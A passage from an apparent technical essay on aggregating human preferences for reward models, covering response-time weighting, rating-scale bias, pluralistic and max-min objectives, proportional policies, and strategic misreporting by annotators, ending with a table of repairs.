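With b = ½, the choices follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In the 70/30 population, people who gain 1 take 0.23 units of time on average, and people who lose 4 take 0.12. The method gives each choice a weight that depends on its speed, so a choice made in 0.12 units has a weight of 2.18 and one made in 0.23 has a weight of 0.42. It then adds the weights of the votes for the first response, subtracts those for the second, and divides by the number of people. Echenique and colleagues prove that these weights make the expected result equal the average gap, whatever the distribution of preferences.

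The developer doesn't need to know b in advance, because the fastest responses reveal it, but everyone must share the same b, which is again the assumption of a shared noise function. Response times could help relax that assumption if the developer also stores annotator codes. In the earlier example, the careful annotator with a gap of ⅓ and the careless one with a gap of 2 both chose their preferred response 73% of the time, but in this model the careful annotator takes 36 times as long. Response times distinguish the two only if inconsistency comes from haste and not from some people having noisier evidence.

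Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They estimated the average weights that people gave to money and delay, and compared the direction of these estimates with the average of separate fits to each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with that average, an angle of roughly 3.6°, while the standard fit levelled off at 0.993–0.994, or roughly 6.5°.

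Both methods did well on this dataset, so it leaves little room to show a large benefit. The separate fits that served as the target also assume equally noisy choices. With long texts, most of the recorded time may be reading time, which depends on the text's length and on the reader. The researchers discuss how to adjust for time not spent deciding, but standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

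### Numerical ratings

Ratings seem the most direct repair, since people can use them to report how much better one response is than another. If everyone's ratings were accurate and on the same scale, 84 people from the 70/30 population would typically be enough to put the average difference two standard errors below zero, which no number of anonymous comparisons would do.

But suppose person i adds a_i rating points for each unit of utility. Offsets cancel when the same person rates both responses, and the average difference in ratings converges to

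E[a_i × gap_i] = E[a_i]·E[gap_i] + Cov(a_i, gap_i)

The average is correct up to a constant factor only if the covariance is zero. This happens when everyone uses the scale the same way, or when differences in scale use are uncorrelated with what people want. If the majority in the 70/30 population use 10 points per unit and the minority use 2, the average difference is 0.7·10 − 0.3·8 = +4.6, so the response with lower average utility gets the higher average score.

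Per-rater shrinkage and anchor labels, described earlier, don't solve this problem, so ratings are most useful when the developer can check the scale against something external, such as shared examples that people plausibly value alike.

### Repairs that change the target

Some researchers think the average is the wrong thing to estimate when people disagree. Their proposals may be better policies, but a score fitted to one of them doesn't measure average utility.

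**Several reward models.** A developer can group annotators by background or past choices and fit one model to each group. Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to find, without grouping annotators, a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the recorded shares of annotator choices. Defenders of this approach want to preserve disagreement through training so that the system can offer several answers or vary them between occasions. Park and colleagues note that adding groups leaves less data for each model, while having too few mixes people who want different things. The developer still decides how many groups there are and how often each model answers.

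A **max-min objective** chooses the policy that is best for whichever group does worst, so a large majority can't outvote a group that suffers badly. But it depends on how utility levels compare across groups, which preference comparisons never reveal. Suppose response A is worth 3 to one group and 0 to another, and B is worth 0 and 1. The worst-off group gets 0 either way. Adding 1 to all the second group's utilities makes A the max-min choice, while adding 2 to all the first group's instead makes it B. Neither change would affect which response anybody prefers.

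Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid an arbitrary zero by measuring each person's utility relative to a coin toss between the two options. They then maximise average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. If the 70/30 question is the only one, a minimum of zero requires the system to toss the coin, because any other policy leaves one side worse off than the toss would. Adding a second question can allow a policy that benefits both sides. Suppose the majority gain 2 from the second question's first option and the minority lose 0.5. If the system sides with the minority on the first question and the majority on the second, the majority gain 0.5 and the minority gain 1.75 compared with tossing a coin on both.

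A minimum of this kind is provably equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. In tests of minimums on Community Alignment, most of the loss in average utility came from a small number of annotators whose protection greatly reduced utility for everyone else. Whoever sets the minimum decides how much of that loss is acceptable.

**Personalised rewards.** If users want different things and an answer affects only the user who receives it, there is little reason to give everyone the same answer. Personalisation reduces the need to decide how much weight each person's preferences get, but doesn't remove it. Weights still matter when an answer affects other people, as with advice about a dispute, and in the features shared across users, which fit the most active annotators best. Halpern and colleagues also report worries that a system tailored to each user will reinforce that user's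 existing views.

Freedman uses personalised reward models as a jury. The language model writes several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates a losing answer, because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result. When people's values shift, the developer collects a few new comparisons and re-estimates only the weights. The voting rule is explicit, unlike the Borda rule implicit in fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons, but someone must choose the jurors.

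**Population-proportional policies.** If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, RLHF and Nash learning without a drift penalty both train a policy to write only the first. If support for that answer fell by two points, the policy would write only the second. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy should instead write each response at least roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first.

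Pairwise data limits those shares but doesn't determine them exactly. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to B and A to C, so the share of people who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest share in any comparison. In the earlier example, where A beats both others 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, at most 60% of people rank A first, 40% B and 10% C. Kim and colleagues construct a policy from the set of populations that fit the data.

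The weights here depend only on how many people hold each preference, not on how strongly they hold it. In the 70/30 population, a proportional policy would write the response 70% of the time, for an average utility of −0.35. This is better than the −0.5 from always writing it and worse than the 0 from never writing it.

### When people have a reason to misreport

Users who know that their feedback will shape a system may have a reason to lie about their preferences, especially if the method takes into account how strongly they feel. Annotators who will never use the system have little reason to lie.

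Suppose three people rate responses A and B out of 10. Two of them give A 7 and B 5, and the third gives A 5 and B 7. A wins by 6.3 to 5.7. If the third person reports 0 and 10 instead, B wins by 6.7 to 4.7. If the others exaggerate too, A can win again, but the ratings then show only which response each person prefers. People can also manipulate response times by clicking quickly to appear more certain.

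People can also gain by lying in plain comparisons. Suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above A above C. If everyone answers honestly, A wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%. If the two who favour B pretend to prefer C to A, A's average drops to 60% and B comes first with 70%. Kim and colleagues prove that neither RLHF nor Nash learning without a drift penalty limits a group's influence by its size. Their own method does, although it doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

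Under a strategy-proof method, nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of such methods that settles each choice between two options by a separate vote. Only the direction of a vote counts, so exaggerating has no effect. Someone who prefers A to C also gains nothing by voting for C, since that can only make the system pick C more often when those are the two options.

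They also prove that RLHF belongs to this family under the five conditions from the previous section, which give it the same average results as a random dictatorship. It then resists exaggeration because it doesn't account for how much people care, which is also why it gets average utility wrong.

This is the usual tradeoff for strategy-proofness. In the 70/30 population, a majority vote picks the wrong response, and a randomly chosen dictator picks it 70% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategy-proof method by Kleine Buening and colleagues. A median limits how far one extreme report can move the result, but in this population the median gap is +1 and the average is −0.5, so the median also favors the wrong response.

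Another way to repair the estimate is to use payments. Park and colleagues ask annotators to spread probability over the possible answers, and charge them for their reports in a way that makes honesty each annotator's best strategy. The estimate can then reflect how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. But the method assumes that money is equally valuable to everyone, and few developers would want to charge their annotators.

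### Choosing a repair

The repairs in the table are for a developer who still wants to estimate average utility. Where two repairs would work, the table lists the one that needs less new data. No repair in the table makes the others unnecessary, so a developer who finds two failures will usually need the repair for each.

| What has failed | Cheapest adequate repair | Extra information | What it still assumes |
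|---|---|---|---|
| One: people want different things | Fit each person's weights on shared features, then average | Annotator codes and at least ten comparisons per person | Everyone's choices are equally noisy |
| Two: the annotators differ from the target population | Reweight the annotators, or recruit the missing groups | Annotators' backgrounds | Annotators think like others in their group |
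| Two: some responses are more divisive, or resemble each other | Fit majorities with the sign estimator | None | People's utility gaps are symmetric around the average |
| Three: some people choose less consistently | Measure decisiveness on golden questions and correct for it | Annotator codes, repeated choices and questions with known answers | People care equally about the golden questions and take the same care elsewhere |
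| Three: some pairs are harder to compare | Fit majorities with the sign estimator | None | The majority is right about every pair |
| Four: most people choose the worse response | Have people judge a sample again with the facts or outcomes in view | Expert checks or delayed judgements | The second judgement is free of the original bias |
| Five: preferences are symmetric but not normal | Fit majorities with the sign estimator | None | Nothing about the shape beyond symmetry |
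| Five: a few people have much stronger preferences | Average separate fits, including milder versions of each difference | Annotator codes and pairs of varying strength | Utility changes in proportion to the features, and noise is shared |
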